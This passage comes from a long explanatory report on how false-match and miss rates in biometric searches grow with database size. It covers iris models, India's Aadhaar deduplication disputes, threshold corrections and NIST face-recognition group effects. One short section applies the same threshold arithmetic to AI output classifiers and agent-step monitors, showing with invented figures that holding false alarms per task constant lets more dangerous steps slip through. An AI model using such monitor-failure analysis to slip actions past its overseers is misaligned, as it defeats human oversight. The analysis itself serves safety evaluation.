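| 0.36 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.34 | 1 in 556,000 | 1 in 476,000 |
| 0.32 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 24 million |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.28 | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

The model is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over a range of more than a million. The bottom row corresponds to about 31 false positives in the whole trial, just enough to satisfy the rule of 30 if they were independent. Grother and colleagues also found that FPIR grew in proportion to gallery size for most algorithms, consistent with the formula. The exceptions came from two developers whose algorithms seem to adjust their scores to the gallery.

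Daugman uses the predicted rates to calculate how many people a system can enrol, using one eye each, before a collision becomes more likely than not. At a threshold of 0.28 and 245 bits of entropy, the capacity is 370,000 people. The rate measured at that threshold would give about 235,000. Entropy varies between ethnic groups from about 225 to 265 bits, which changes the capacity from 134,000 to 1.02 million.

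At a threshold of 0.24, the capacity for 245 bits rises to 66 million, but this implies an FMR of about one in three quadrillion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take nearly 8,000 times as many comparisons as the trial made. The 66 million figure therefore depends on the coin-tossing model remaining accurate well beyond the tested range. Grother and colleagues warn that projections beyond their gallery of 3.9 million need a validated model.

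The same caution applies to Daugman's largest figure, a capacity of about 12 billion people, which is more than the world's population. It assumes that a system requires both eyes to match at a threshold of 0.29 and that the two eyes are independent, which gives a false match rate of about 10^−20. No test could check a rate that low directly. Requiring both eyes also means that one bad photograph is enough for the system to miss somebody.

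### The search for iris doppelgängers

An average false match rate can hide people who resemble many strangers. *Searching for doppelgängers* (Daugman and Downing, 2015) looked for such people among the 632,500 irises from the United Arab Emirates. Daugman and Downing compared every iris in one half of the set with every iris in the other half. These 100 billion comparisons gave a separate distribution of scores for each of 316,250 irises.

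The usual adjustment for the amount of visible iris might have hidden real differences or created false ones. Daugman and Downing therefore switched it off and kept only comparisons based on nearly the same number of bits, between 906 and 916. About 250,000 irises still had more than 5,000 comparisons each. At a threshold of 0.37, the overall FMR was 0.076%, and the irises departed from it as follows:

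| The iris's own FMR exceeds the overall FMR | Share of irises |
|---|---|
| by any amount | 36% |
| more than 2 times | 12% |
| more than 3 times | 4% |
| more than 5 times | 0.57% |
| more than 10 times | 0.0036% (9 irises) |

Daugman and Downing concluded that under 1% of the population departs from the common distribution in a way that matters. Some of the smaller departures are probably due to chance, because an average iris had only about 11 false matches.

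However, 0.37 is a very lenient threshold. The researchers chose it because a stricter one would have produced too few false matches to compare individuals. Differences between individuals should grow as the threshold tightens. The researchers suspect that the unusual irises have unusually high or low entropy. In the coin-tossing model, an iris with 225 bits of entropy has about four times the false match rate of one with 265 bits at a threshold of 0.37, but almost 60 times at 0.28 and about 300 times at 0.24. So the study is good evidence that extreme doppelgängers are rare, but weaker evidence that everyone's risk is nearly equal at the thresholds a national database would use.

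### Moving the threshold as the gallery grows

An operator who wants to hold FPIR at a target α can solve the search formula for FMR:

FMR = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) ≈ α/N.

Statisticians call the exact expression the Šidák correction and the approximation the Bonferroni correction, and use them when one study contains many tests. If a laboratory tests 20 useless drugs and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. To bring the overall chance back to 5%, the chance for each test must fall to 0.25% under Bonferroni or 0.256% under Šidák. A search of a gallery is the same problem with N comparisons in place of 20 drugs. For an FPIR of 1% in a gallery of a million, the two corrections give FMRs of 1 and 1.005 in 100 million, a negligible difference. Bonferroni has the advantage of holding however the comparisons depend on each other.

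An all-pairs check makes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so that number replaces N in the formula. Durbet and colleagues arrive at this form of the Šidák formula when they calculate the highest acceptable false match rate for a database.

The operator then has to find the threshold that gives this FMR. Grother and colleagues found that for some algorithms the logarithm of FPIR was roughly a straight line when plotted against the threshold. Each tenfold increase in the gallery then requires a step of the same size. For IrisCodes the step is about 0.01. By Daugman's predictions, an operator can go from a million people to a billion and keep FPIR near 1% by lowering the threshold from 0.31 to 0.28. (With the measured rate at 0.28, it would be about 2.5%.)

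Daugman built such a rule into his algorithms, as he explains in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*. He credits the rule with letting the Emirates system make 3 billion comparisons a day without false matches. If the threshold were fixed, the probability of a false match would grow with the number of comparisons, and the rule cancels that increase.

The operator must also decide which comparisons to count. Dividing the target risk by the gallery size controls the risk of one search, but an impostor may try many times. Durbet and colleagues calculate how many random samples an attacker needs to match at least one person in the database. At an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of 1,000, about 690 attempts give the attacker an even chance of a match. To keep the overall risk at the target across 1,000 attempts, the operator has to divide by another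 1,000.

### What a stricter threshold costs

For IrisCodes, a stricter threshold usually causes few extra missed matches between images of the same eye. According to Daugman, NIST's results show that an operator can cut the false match rate by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 without doubling the rate of missed matches. Most misses happen because the person blinked, moved or looked sideways, and images taken then often fail at a lenient threshold too.

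Recent results are less uniform. In NIST's *IREX 10*, a continuing test of iris algorithms, one developer's algorithm searched a gallery of 500,000 people. When NIST tightened the algorithm's threshold to cut FPIR from 1% to 0.1%, the miss rate rose from 0.51% to 0.61% with two eyes, but from 1.2% to 11.3% with one. Mislabelled records could cause this jump. If two good images of the same eye are labelled as different people, their match counts as a false positive, and only an extremely strict threshold would reject it. The algorithm may also be worse with one eye.

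A stricter threshold causes more missed matches when the scores of matching and non-matching pairs overlap more. Grother and colleagues compared iris and face recognition in galleries of 1.6 million, at thresholds that allowed one false positive per 16 billion comparisons. The iris algorithms missed about 2% of enrolled people and the face algorithms about 20%. Face recognition has improved greatly since 2012, but the comparison shows that the same limit on false positives can cause ten times as many misses in one technology as in another.

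### What the corrections cannot repair

Both corrections assume that the relation between threshold and FMR is known. If the true FMR is ten times the estimate, FPIR will be about ten times the target. The corrections also require stricter thresholds, where test data are scarce. An FPIR of 1% in a gallery of a million requires an FMR of one in 100 million. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes 300 million independent comparisons without a false match, so a test with a million comparisons can't show which threshold is strict enough.

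An error rate measured in even a very large test may not hold for another set of images. At a threshold of 0.28, Grother and colleagues measured a false match rate (FMR) about 40 times lower than the rate in Daugman's 2006 calibration from the Emirates database. They didn't know why, but suggested that the cause might be better algorithms, or photographs in which someone held the eye wide open. An operator who relied on the lower rate when the higher one applied would get about 40 times as many false matches as expected, even if the formula for setting the threshold was sound.

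A correction also requires an adjustable threshold. A language model that writes answers has no setting that makes false statements a thousand times rarer in exchange for more of some other, measurable error. Its developer can retrain it, limit its use or add a component that has a threshold. One such component is an output classifier, a second model that scores each answer for signs of harm and blocks it if the score is too high. Classifiers that screen users' requests, monitors that check the actions of AI agents, and systems that pass a question to a person when the model's confidence is low also use thresholds.

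Consider a monitor that checks every step of an agent's task and stops the task if one step looks dangerous. The steps correspond to the comparisons in a search. Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous steps follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages are five standard deviations apart. The developer wants to stop no more than 1% of harmless tasks:

| Steps in the task | Allowed false alarms per step | Dangerous steps missed |
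|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 40% |

These numbers are invented, but any monitor whose scores for safe and dangerous steps overlap has the same trade-off. The correction keeps false alarms per task constant, but it also lets through more of the dangerous steps.

For an output classifier, the most serious failure may be letting a harmful answer through. The threshold then has to move the other way as use grows. If harmful requests become ten times as common, the developer must cut the miss rate tenfold to keep the expected number of harmful answers constant. With the same two curves, cutting misses from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of harmless answers blocked from 0.4% to 2.8%. A service that handles 4.4 billion mostly harmless messages a day would then wrongly block about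 124 million answers a day instead of 16 million.

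## What did India's identity database show about extrapolating to a billion people?

India's national identity system, Aadhaar, gives each resident a 12-digit number and uses biometrics to stop anyone from getting two. The agency that runs it, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), records ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph of the face, and searches for a match among everyone already enrolled. It issued the first number in September 2010, when India had about 1.2 billion people. The database now holds 1.55 billion records, partly because UIDAI doesn't delete the records of people who have died. No earlier biometric system had come close to this size, so predicting the error rates required extrapolation.

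In this system, a false positive wrongly matches a new applicant to someone already enrolled, and the applicant may be denied a number as a result. A false negative lets someone enrol twice and get a second number.

The authority knew it was extrapolating. In December 2009 its own expert committee warned that nobody had properly analysed the step from fifty million records to a billion, and that the published results came from Western populations. The committee expected fingerprints to catch at least 95% of duplicates. In *Aadhaar and Biometrics* (2016), Ram Sewak Sharma, the authority's director general until 2014, recalls the fear that the other 5% would leave 60 million people with two numbers. But that calculation applies the miss rate to the whole population, and a search can only miss people who enrol more than once. Sharma's later paper, *UIDAI's Public Policy Innovations* (2016),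 corrects this by assuming that 0.05% of people try to enrol twice, which gives 30,000 duplicates. By then the authority had long since added iris scans to the fingerprints, against the wishes of much of the government.

### A trial with two sets of 20,000 people

Between March and June 2010 the authority ran a trial in mostly rural parts of Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka and Bihar. It enrolled about 75,000 people, then enrolled 60,000 of them again three weeks later to create known duplicates. It used two sets of 20,000 people for the matching analysis. UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* (2012) reports that fingerprints and irises together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone. The authority concluded that it could reasonably expect to extend the method to the whole country.

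The threshold in the trial report gave a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.0025%, or one search in 40,000. If the authority ran one search for each of the 40,000 people, this threshold depends on a single false positive. The exact 95% interval for one failure in 40,000 runs from 0.00006% to 0.014%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end.

The small gallery was a bigger problem. An FPIR of 0.0025% in a gallery of 20,000 implies a false match rate (FMR) of 1.25 per billion comparisons. If every comparison carries that risk, then at the same threshold FPIR reaches 10% at 84 million people and 78% at 1.2 billion. The national system therefore needed a much stricter threshold, and the trial could not show where to set it. Keeping FPIR at 0.0025% with 1.2 billion people requires an FMR of about 2 in 100 trillion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes about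 144 trillion independent comparisons without a false match, and the trial had about 800 million. By the end of 2011 the live system was making 100 trillion comparisons a day, so it reached 144 trillion in about a day and a half, but those comparisons repeatedly reused the same records and were far from independent.

### Eighteen trillion false positives, or 30,000

David Moss, who had campaigned against Britain's identity cards for eight years, used the trial to argue that the project was impossible. In *India's ID card scheme – drowning in a sea of false positives* (2011), he calculated that 1.2 billion people form 7.2 × 10^17 pairs, multiplied this by 0.0025%, and got 18 trillion false positives, or 15,000 per resident. Moneylife's *How UIDAI goofed up pilot test results to press forward* (2011) repeated the number.

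Moss had mistaken a rate per search for a rate per comparison. In its reply, which Sharma reprints, the authority pointed out that enrolling 1.2 billion people takes 1.2 billion searches. With a 0.0025% chance of a false positive in each search, that makes 30,000 false positives in total, or 25 a day if a million people enrol daily.

The authority was right about the error, but its own figure was a target rather than a forecast. It assumed that FPIR would be the same in a gallery of 1.2 billion as in one of 20,000. The reply conceded that FPIR grows linearly with the gallery, and said that the authority could hold it constant by tuning the system, which would miss more duplicates. It did not estimate how many more. If the trial's threshold were left unchanged, the implied FMR of 1.25 per billion would produce about 900 million false pairs. That is one 20,000th of Moss's prediction and 30,000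 times the authority's figure.

Moss also raised two questions that were better than his arithmetic. He asked whether results from 20,000 people could predict results for 1.2 billion, and how the authority had picked 20,000 of the 60,000 who came back for the second session.

### The live system at 84 million

At the end of 2011, the authority measured the working system, whose gallery then held 84 million people. Srikanth Nadhamuni, the authority's head of technology, gives the counts in *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*. Four million searches for new people produced 2,309 false positives, an FPIR of 0.057%. About 32,000 searches for people already enrolled produced 11 misses, a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 0.035%.

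To count errors in a live system, the authority had to know which people were really duplicates. It had hired three companies to run separate matching programs on the same gallery, so it could compare their answers and have staff review the disagreements. It also mixed test cases in with the real ones without telling the companies. But comparing the programs does not reveal a duplicate that all three miss, and such misses make the measured FNIR too low. All three could well miss a duplicate enrollment by a person with worn fingertips and cataracts.

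Nadhamuni's slides describe a separate check that avoids this problem. The authority took 21,000 duplicates that it had identified from names, addresses and other personal details, and searched for them in a gallery of 130 million. The slides give the FNIR as 0.0004%, but even one miss in 21,000 would be about 0.005%. The figure was probably 0.0004 as a fraction, or 0.04%, which would mean about eight misses and agree well with the first measurement. Nadhamuni adds that these duplicates seemed to have better images than the population as a whole, so this check may also understate the FNIR.

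The FPIR estimate is much more precise than the FNIR estimate because it is based on 2,309 false positives, while the FNIR is based on only 11 misses. Chance could shift the FPIR by about 4% of its value either way, but the true FNIR could be between 0.017% and 0.062%.

The FPIR of 0.057% was 23 times the 0.0025% that the authority had called its requirement in the reply to Moss. Staff had to review about 570 cases per million enrolments instead of 25, but this was still easy to do. The authority said it was "safe to conclude" that the system would handle the entire population, and forecast only a few thousand duplicate numbers at full enrolment. This forecast is consistent with a simple calculation. If 0.5% of 1.2 billion enrolments are repeat attempts, there are 6 million of them, and at an FNIR of 0.035% the system would miss 2,100.

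This is a reasonable forecast if the threshold stays fixed, because the chance of missing someone then hardly depends on the size of the gallery. False positives would still increase, but the authority expected them to stay at "manageable values" and published no number.

The forecast also covered only the duplicates that get past the matching programs. In late 2012 the authority cancelled 384,000 of the 410,000 numbers it had issued under a clause for biometric exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Phase II of Aadhaar aims to ramp up enrollment* (2013). A cancelled number isn't necessarily a duplicate, but the cancellations outnumbered the duplicates forecast for the whole country by about 180 to one, and no one could have predicted them by measuring the matching programs.

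### One person in 121

Four years later, Hans Verghese Mathews, a mathematician at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru, calculated the missing number in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (2016). He used the authority's own measurement and assumed that every comparison carries the same risk.

He first divided the search error rate of 0.0577% by 84 million to get the error rate per comparison, an FMR of about 6.9 × 10^−12, or one false match in 146 billion comparisons. He then multiplied this by the 7.2 × 10^17 pairs that 1.2 billion people form, which gives 4.95 million false matches. Each false match involves two people, and very few people belong to more than one such pair, so about 9.9 million people, or one in 121, would match somebody else.

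The share of enrolments that the system flags is only half the share of people whose biometrics match someone else's. When two people with matching biometrics enrol, the system flags only the second, because the first enrolled before there was a match in the gallery.

| People enrolled | Enrolments flagged | Share of enrolments | People who match someone | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 billion | 3.44 million | 1 in 291 | 6.89 million | 1 in 145 |
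| 1.2 billion | 4.95 million | 1 in 243 | 9.92 million | 1 in 121 |
| 1.5 billion | 7.73 million | 1 in 194 | 15.5 million | 1 in 97 |

The number of flagged enrolments matters to the authority's reviewers, but the number of people who match someone else is more relevant to a judge who wants to know whether biometrics identify each Indian uniquely. One in 121 is also roughly the chance that the next new applicant gets a false positive once the gallery holds 1.2 billion people. The average over all enrolments is half that, because the gallery was, on average, half full when people applied.

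Mathews slightly overcounts people who belong to several pairs. Counting each person once under his assumptions gives an expected 9.86 million people out of 1.2 billion, or one in 122, so the error makes no practical difference.

He concluded that biometrics with so many matches cannot be said to identify people uniquely. His result is less alarming for the review staff. With the gallery near 1.2 billion and a million people enrolling each day, they would see about 8,200 false positives a day instead of 570. That is a lot of work, but far less than Moss's 18 trillion would require.

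### The authority's reply

Two weeks later the authority answered with *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), which accuses Mathews of "serious mathematical errors" and calls the problem he reported "non-existent". Mathews's rejoinder, *A request for specifics* (2016), quotes the authority's main arguments and a further response from September 2016. The authority held that nobody can derive the growth of FPIR mathematically and that engineers have to measure it. It argued that one data point is not enough for an extrapolation, especially in a system that combines several traits. It also objected that Mathews had ignored the manual review, which ensures that nobody is denied a number because of a false positive.

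The argument about the single data point is correct if the shape of the curve is unknown, because a straight line, a square root and many other curves fit one measurement equally well. Mathews answered that he had deduced the shape from the formula for independent comparisons, and he asked the authority to say which step was wrong. It never did. The authority now told Mathews he could not use a linear curve, but his colleague Pranesh Prakash (2016) found that it had used one itself in its 2012 report, where it wrote that "FPIR rate grows linearly with the database size".

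But Mathews also assumed that the FMR would stay the same as the gallery grew from 84 million to 1.2 billion people. The FMR depends on the threshold, the matching programs and the quality of the images, all of which the authority could change. The reply to Moss had said that the authority would adjust the threshold. To keep FPIR at 0.057% with 1.2 billion people, it had to cut the FMR by a factor of 14.

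The authority argued that the curve relating false positives to misses becomes flatter as a system combines more biometric traits. Prakash objected that an operator uses this curve to choose a threshold before measuring FPIR, and that the 0.057% already came from all ten fingers and both irises. That objection is a good answer to the claim that Mathews had miscalculated. But the flatness of the curve does matter for a question Mathews did not ask, which is how many more duplicates the system would miss if its FMR were 14 times lower. If the curve is flat, it would miss hardly any more. The authority could have shown this with its live gallery and thousands of known duplicates, but it offered a general claim about biometric systems instead.

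The argument about review is sound but incomplete. A flagged applicant whom a reviewer clears still gets a number after a short delay. Mathews replied that his paper did not deal with the handling of false positives, which is true but makes it harder to justify a title about flaws in the process. However, the authority had said only that a "negligible" number of people were wrongly refused after review. The argument also depends on its reviewers staying just as careful with 14 times as many cases.

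In its September 2016 response, the authority also used the wrong denominator, five years after correcting Moss's. It said that Mathews had projected false positives for one in 145 *enrolments*, but in his table that is the share of people who match someone when a billion have enrolled. The share of enrolments is one in 291.

Mathews had shown what would happen if the authority kept the 2011 settings, and the authority had explained why it could change them. Finding out what actually happened required a later measurement of FPIR or FNIR, and the authority released none during the dispute. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* (2021) still found little or no public information about how the search for duplicates worked in practice.

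### From one million records to 220 million

The first public figures for a range of gallery sizes came ten years after the dispute, in *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a new search system that the authority's staff and researchers from IIIT Hyderabad and Michigan State University built from open-source models. The system converts each person's fingerprints, irises and face into 3,456 numbers, then scores how well two people match by a weighted sum over these traits.

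Combining traits greatly reduces the share of duplicates the system misses. In a gallery of 20 million, at an FPIR of 0.1%, it misses 64% using only the face and 60% using a single finger. With all ten fingers it misses 1.3%, and adding both irises reduces this ninefold, to 0.14%. The authority had found a similar improvement from adding irises in 2010, with a gallery a thousand times smaller.

The researchers then varied the size of the gallery. They used about 35,000 test searches for adults who should not be in it and 38,000 for adults who should. Staff checked both groups by hand. For each gallery, the researchers report the FNIR at the threshold where FPIR is 0.1%. This gives the share of duplicates missed when false positives are held to that rate, a figure the earlier dispute lacked.

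The right-hand column below is this report's own calculation, which extends a power law drawn through the results for the first and fourth galleries. Koner and colleagues did not fit a curve to these results.

| Gallery | Measured FNIR | Power law through 1 and 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 5 million | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| 10 million | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| 20 million | 0.28% | 0.28% |
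| 50 million | 0.4% | 0.34% |
| 100 million | 1.2% | 0.39% |
| 150 million | 2.2% | 0.43% |
| 200 million | 3.0% | 0.45% |
| 220 million | 4.0% | 0.46% |

The power law has the form FNIR = a × N^b. The two chosen points give b = ln(0.28/0.15)/ln 20 = 0.21, so a gallery ten times as large has about 1.6 times the miss rate. The curve is also right to within 5% at 5 and 10 million, which were not used to fit it, so a forecaster who had only the first four galleries would have had good reason to trust it.

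For a gallery of 220 million, the curve predicts 0.46%, roughly a ninth of the 4% that the researchers measured. The curve fits over a 20-fold range of gallery sizes, and this prediction extends it by only another factor of 11. Waiting for the result at 50 million would not have helped much, because a power law through the results at 1 and 50 million predicts 0.58% at 220 million, about a seventh of the measured figure.

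Extrapolating from the larger galleries is no more reliable. When the gallery grows 4.4 times, from 50 to 220 million, misses grow tenfold, which gives an exponent of 1.55. Extending that curve to the full database of 1.55 billion gives a miss rate of 83% for duplicates, while extending the curve through 1 and 20 million gives 0.7%. Both projections come from the same experiment, and there is no good reason to believe either.

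### How solid is the series?

The jump is too large to be chance. With about 38,000 searches, an FNIR of 0.15% is 57 misses and an FNIR of 4% is about 1,500. The FNIR values themselves are less certain, because the paper has three different values for what looks like the same quantity, the FNIR for a gallery of 20 million at an FPIR of 0.1%. It is 0.28% in the comparison of gallery sizes (which would be 106 misses), 0.05% in the table of main results (18 misses), and 0.01% in the comparison of traits (which would be about four). Differences this large must come from the test set-up or from mistakes. If 0.05% is the right starting point, the rise to 220 million is 84-fold instead of 14-fold, and a curve fitted to the smaller galleries would probably do even worse.

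The threshold is also less certain than you might expect from 34,812 searches, because at every gallery size the researchers had to set it so that only about 35 of those searches scored above it. The FPIR of 0.1% in the main results comes from 35 false positives, which is just enough to meet the rule of 30, and its exact 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 0.14%.

Mislabelled records may have caused the jump in misses in NIST's recent iris tests, and they could easily disturb a threshold that depends on so few cases. Suppose 40 of the people who should be absent from the gallery have in fact enrolled under another number. A gallery of 20 million, a sample of about 1% of the database, would contain hardly any of their other records. A larger gallery would contain more of them, and once it contained more than 35, the threshold would have to rise into the range of true match scores and misses would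 increase sharply.

One result fits this explanation. When Koner and colleagues allow an FPIR of 0.5% at 220 million, or about 174 false positives instead of 35, FNIR falls from 4% to 0.3%. But a small group of people who really do resemble many others could produce the same pattern. The researchers don't report what the highest-scoring cases were. Checking those few dozen pairs by hand would probably show which explanation is right.

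The larger galleries also came from only 11 states. Three random samples of 20 million from this pool gave nearly the same results, which shows that random variation between samples matters little at that size. These results can't show how well the system would work for people from the rest of India.

### What remains unmeasured

In the 2012 measurement, the commercial programs missed 0.035% of duplicates in a gallery of 84 million. The new system missed 1.2% at 100 million, with a slightly looser limit on false positives. On the authority's shared benchmark, however, the new system does as well as or better than the three commercial systems now in use. That benchmark has only 20 million people, because the commercial systems were not available for larger tests. All four systems have therefore been compared only at sizes where the new system's miss rate is still flat. The commercial systems'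 miss rates may or may not also rise at 100 million, and the older method of comparing programs with each other may have hidden some of their misses.

The authority has become much more tolerant of false positives. It told Moss that its requirement was 0.0025%. It measured 0.057% in 2011, and its specification for matching systems now allows 0.5%. At a million enrolments a day, these rates mean 25, 570 and 5,000 false positives to review each day. Over 1.2 billion enrolments, 0.5% would be 6 million, more than the 4.95 million that Mathews predicted and the authority dismissed. This suggests that the authority can tolerate false positives on the scale he described, but it doesn't prove his forecast right, because the specification is a limit and the rate in the live database remains unpublished.

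The same specification limits FNIR to 0.1%. At 220 million people, a seventh of the database, the new system's FNIR is three times that limit, even when allowed the full 0.5% of false positives. Koner and colleagues write that they are now scaling the system to all 1.55 billion records, and that this will take significant innovations in modeling, training and engineering.

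## Why does error grow faster or slower than the simple formula?

The simple formula, FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, uses one false match rate for everybody. The actual rate depends on who is in the search photograph and who is in the gallery, and some search programs adjust their scores as the gallery grows. Either effect can make the error rate in a large gallery several times higher or lower than the formula predicts. Queries to a language model also differ in risk, which changes how quickly failures appear when people ask the same thing many times.

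### Two groups in one gallery

NIST extends the formula to a population made up of groups, defined for example by age, sex and country of birth. Let FMR_ij be the false match rate between a searched person from group i and an enrolled person from group j, and let n_j be the number of people from group j in the gallery. For a search for someone from group i who is not enrolled, the formula becomes

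FPIR_i = 1 − Π_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j).

When the rates are low, this is close to

FPIR_i = Σ_j FMR_ij n_j.

Take an invented gallery of 90,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B. Two different people match falsely once in 100 million comparisons if both belong to A, once in 10 million if both belong to B, and once in a billion if they come from different groups. Then

FPIR_A = 90,000 × 10^−8 + 10,000 × 10^−9 = 0.091%

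FPIR_B = 90,000 × 10^−9 + 10,000 × 10^−7 = 0.109%.

Members of B are ten times as easy to confuse with each other, but their FPIR is only slightly higher because so few of them are enrolled. If 90% of searches are for people from A, the overall FPIR is 0.093%.

Now the gallery doubles to 200,000. The simple formula predicts an overall FPIR of 0.186%, whoever the new people are. The group model gives a different answer for each way of doubling:

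| Gallery | FPIR for A | FPIR for B | Overall FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90,000 A and 10,000 B | 0.091% | 0.109% | 0.093% |
| Same mix: 180,000 A and 20,000 B | 0.182% | 0.218% | 0.186% |
| Only A added: 190,000 A and 10,000 B | 0.191% | 0.119% | 0.184% |
| Only B added: 90,000 A and 110,000 B | 0.101% | 1.109% | 0.202% |

The simple formula is right if the mix stays the same. In the bottom row it still gives nearly the right overall rate, but FPIR for members of B has risen tenfold. The overall rate hides this because only a tenth of the searches are for them. If the operator also starts searching for people in proportion to the new gallery, 55% of searches are for B and the overall FPIR is 0.65%, seven times the original. This could easily happen when a police force merges its photographs with a neighbouring region's and then takes over that region's searches.

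NIST has measured larger differences than the tenfold one in this example. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), compares men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries, using one algorithm at one threshold. Two different men falsely matched once in 24,000 comparisons when both came from Poland and once in 1,550 when both came from Ghana. For many pairs from different continents, such as a Pole and a Ghanaian, the rate was about one in a million or lower.

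At that threshold, the formula would give an FPIR of about 4% for a Polish man in a gallery of 1,000 Polish men of his age, and 48% for a Ghanaian in a gallery of 1,000 Ghanaians. An operator running searches would use a much stricter threshold, but the differences remain. In Grother's slides, the marked examples for search algorithms at thresholds nominally set for an FPIR of 0.2% range from about one false positive in 1,300 searches for eastern European men to one in 16 for East Asian women.

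### Broad and narrow homogeneity

NIST describes two special cases of the group model. In the first, called broad homogeneity, every pair of strangers has the same false match rate, f, whichever groups they come from. The group model then reduces to the simple formula, so everyone's FPIR is about N × f. Broad homogeneity is widely thought to hold for fingerprints and irises, which fits the iris results of the coin-tossing model.

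Under narrow homogeneity, false matches occur only within a group, and every group has the same rate f. A person's FPIR is f × n_i, where n_i is the number of people enrolled from that person's group. If f is one in 100 million and the gallery has the original 90,000 people from A and 10,000 from B, FPIR would be 0.1% for everybody under broad homogeneity, but 0.09% for A and 0.01% for B under narrow homogeneity. The larger group has nine times the risk, although the algorithm is equally good at telling members of either group apart.

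For the same f, narrow homogeneity produces fewer false positives overall, because most pairs from different groups can't match. NIST notes that this isn't necessarily an advantage, since the operator of a broadly homogeneous system could choose a stricter threshold to lower f.

Face recognition lies between the two cases. Most false matches occur within a group, but some occur between groups, and the rate within a group differs from one group to another. NIST mentions false matches between males and females aged 12 to 20, which are common enough to matter.

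This affects how a tester should build a test gallery. Suppose a tester draws equal numbers from eight groups, and false matches occur only within groups. Each person can then falsely match only an eighth of the gallery. A national database of the same size, with nearly everyone from one group, would have an FPIR about eight times as high. If the tester scaled the measured FPIR up to a national population of 100 million, the result would be too low by the same factor. Running more searches wouldn't correct this, because they make the estimate more precise only for a gallery with the same mix.

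### Algorithms whose false positive rate stays flat

Some face algorithms adjust the highest scores between strangers so that FPIR stays constant as N grows. NIST cites a SenseTime algorithm as an example where FPIR grows in proportion to N, and an NEC algorithm as one that does not follow the formula.

Developers submit their programs to NIST as sealed software and don't disclose how they work, but it is easy to see how such a program could work. Suppose that for high scores the false match rate falls exponentially with the threshold T:

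FMR(T) = e^(−λT), so FPIR ≈ N × e^(−λT).

If the program subtracts (ln N)/λ from every score, a stranger needs an original score of T + (ln N)/λ to reach the threshold. Then

FPIR ≈ N × e^(−λT − ln N) = e^(−λT),

and N has disappeared. If one extra point of score makes false matches ten times rarer, for example, the program takes off one more point each time the gallery grows tenfold.

The subtraction also lowers the scores of correct matches, since the program can't identify them in advance. It therefore has the same effect as a threshold that rises with gallery size, like the one in Daugman's iris algorithms, and again causes more missed matches. An operator who sees a flat FPIR still has to measure FNIR at several gallery sizes.

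NIST also finds that these algorithms reduce the differences in FPIR between groups, possibly because an algorithm can estimate the correction for each search from that search's highest scores. Someone who resembles many people in the gallery gets many high scores, so the algorithm subtracts more. That would make false matches less likely for this person, but it would also make a correct match harder to find. Groups with equal false positive rates could then have unequal miss rates.

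For such an algorithm, the simple formula greatly overstates the growth of false positives. A tester who measures an FPIR of 0.1% in a gallery of 100,000 would use the formula to forecast 1% for a gallery of a million, but the true rate would stay at 0.1%.

### Twelve million faces

NIST has also measured how misses grow with the gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covers 203 algorithms, submitted in 2018, and uses police photographs of about 12 million people. It ran the same 154,549 searches for enrolled people against galleries of different sizes:

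| Algorithm and measure | Missed in a gallery of 640,000 | Missed in a gallery of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-2, right person not ranked first, one photo per person | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| NEC-2, right person not in top 50, all photos | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Microsoft-5, right person not in top 50, all photos | 0.04% | 0.06% |

The miss rate in the top row rose by only a fifth when the gallery grew almost 19-fold. NIST describes the increase as roughly a power law, a × N^b, with b around 0.06 for some of the more accurate algorithms. At that exponent, a tenfold larger gallery has 15% more misses. The miss rate rises slowly because a larger gallery causes a new miss only when one of the added people scores higher than the right person, which almost never happens with a good photograph.

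Part of the slow growth comes from bad records, because a constant number of unavoidable misses makes the total error grow by a smaller proportion. When NIST removed pictures without a face, side views and known labelling errors, the miss rate in the top row fell from 0.31% to 0.13%. The other 0.18 percentage points came from records that no algorithm could be expected to match. If these records caused the same number of misses in the smaller gallery, the remaining miss rate rose from 0.08% to 0.13%, which gives an exponent of about 0.17 instead of 0.06.

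The choice of exponent matters little over another factor of 100. For 1.2 billion people, an exponent of 0.06 gives a miss rate of 0.41%. Extending the two parts separately gives 0.46%. But both forecasts assume that the curve keeps its shape, and the Aadhaar miss rate also followed a slow power law up to 20 million people before it rose steeply. (That was at a fixed FPIR, which is a harder test.)

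These measurements also leave out false positives. NIST set the threshold to zero, so every search returned a list of candidates and the FPIR was 100%. A person then had to decide whether any of the candidates was right.

Results were far worse when NIST raised the threshold so that only one search in 1,000 produced a false positive. The best of the nine algorithms, NEC-3, then missed 7.9% of enrolled people in the gallery of 12 million, and all but two missed more than 10%. NEC-3's miss rate stayed fairly flat until false positives fell to about one in 400 searches, then rose quickly. NIST attributes this to an overlap between the highest scores from different people and low scores from correct matches. The low scores come from poor photographs and ageing, and the high ones from lookalikes, twins and people enrolled under two identities.

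### Twins and the lowest reachable false positive rate

A stricter threshold eventually stops reducing false matches, because face algorithms can rarely tell identical twins apart. According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins.

If the threshold can't separate identical twins, the false positives they cause depend only on how many of them have a sibling in the gallery:

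FPIR from identical twins ≈ share of people with an identical twin × share of the population enrolled.

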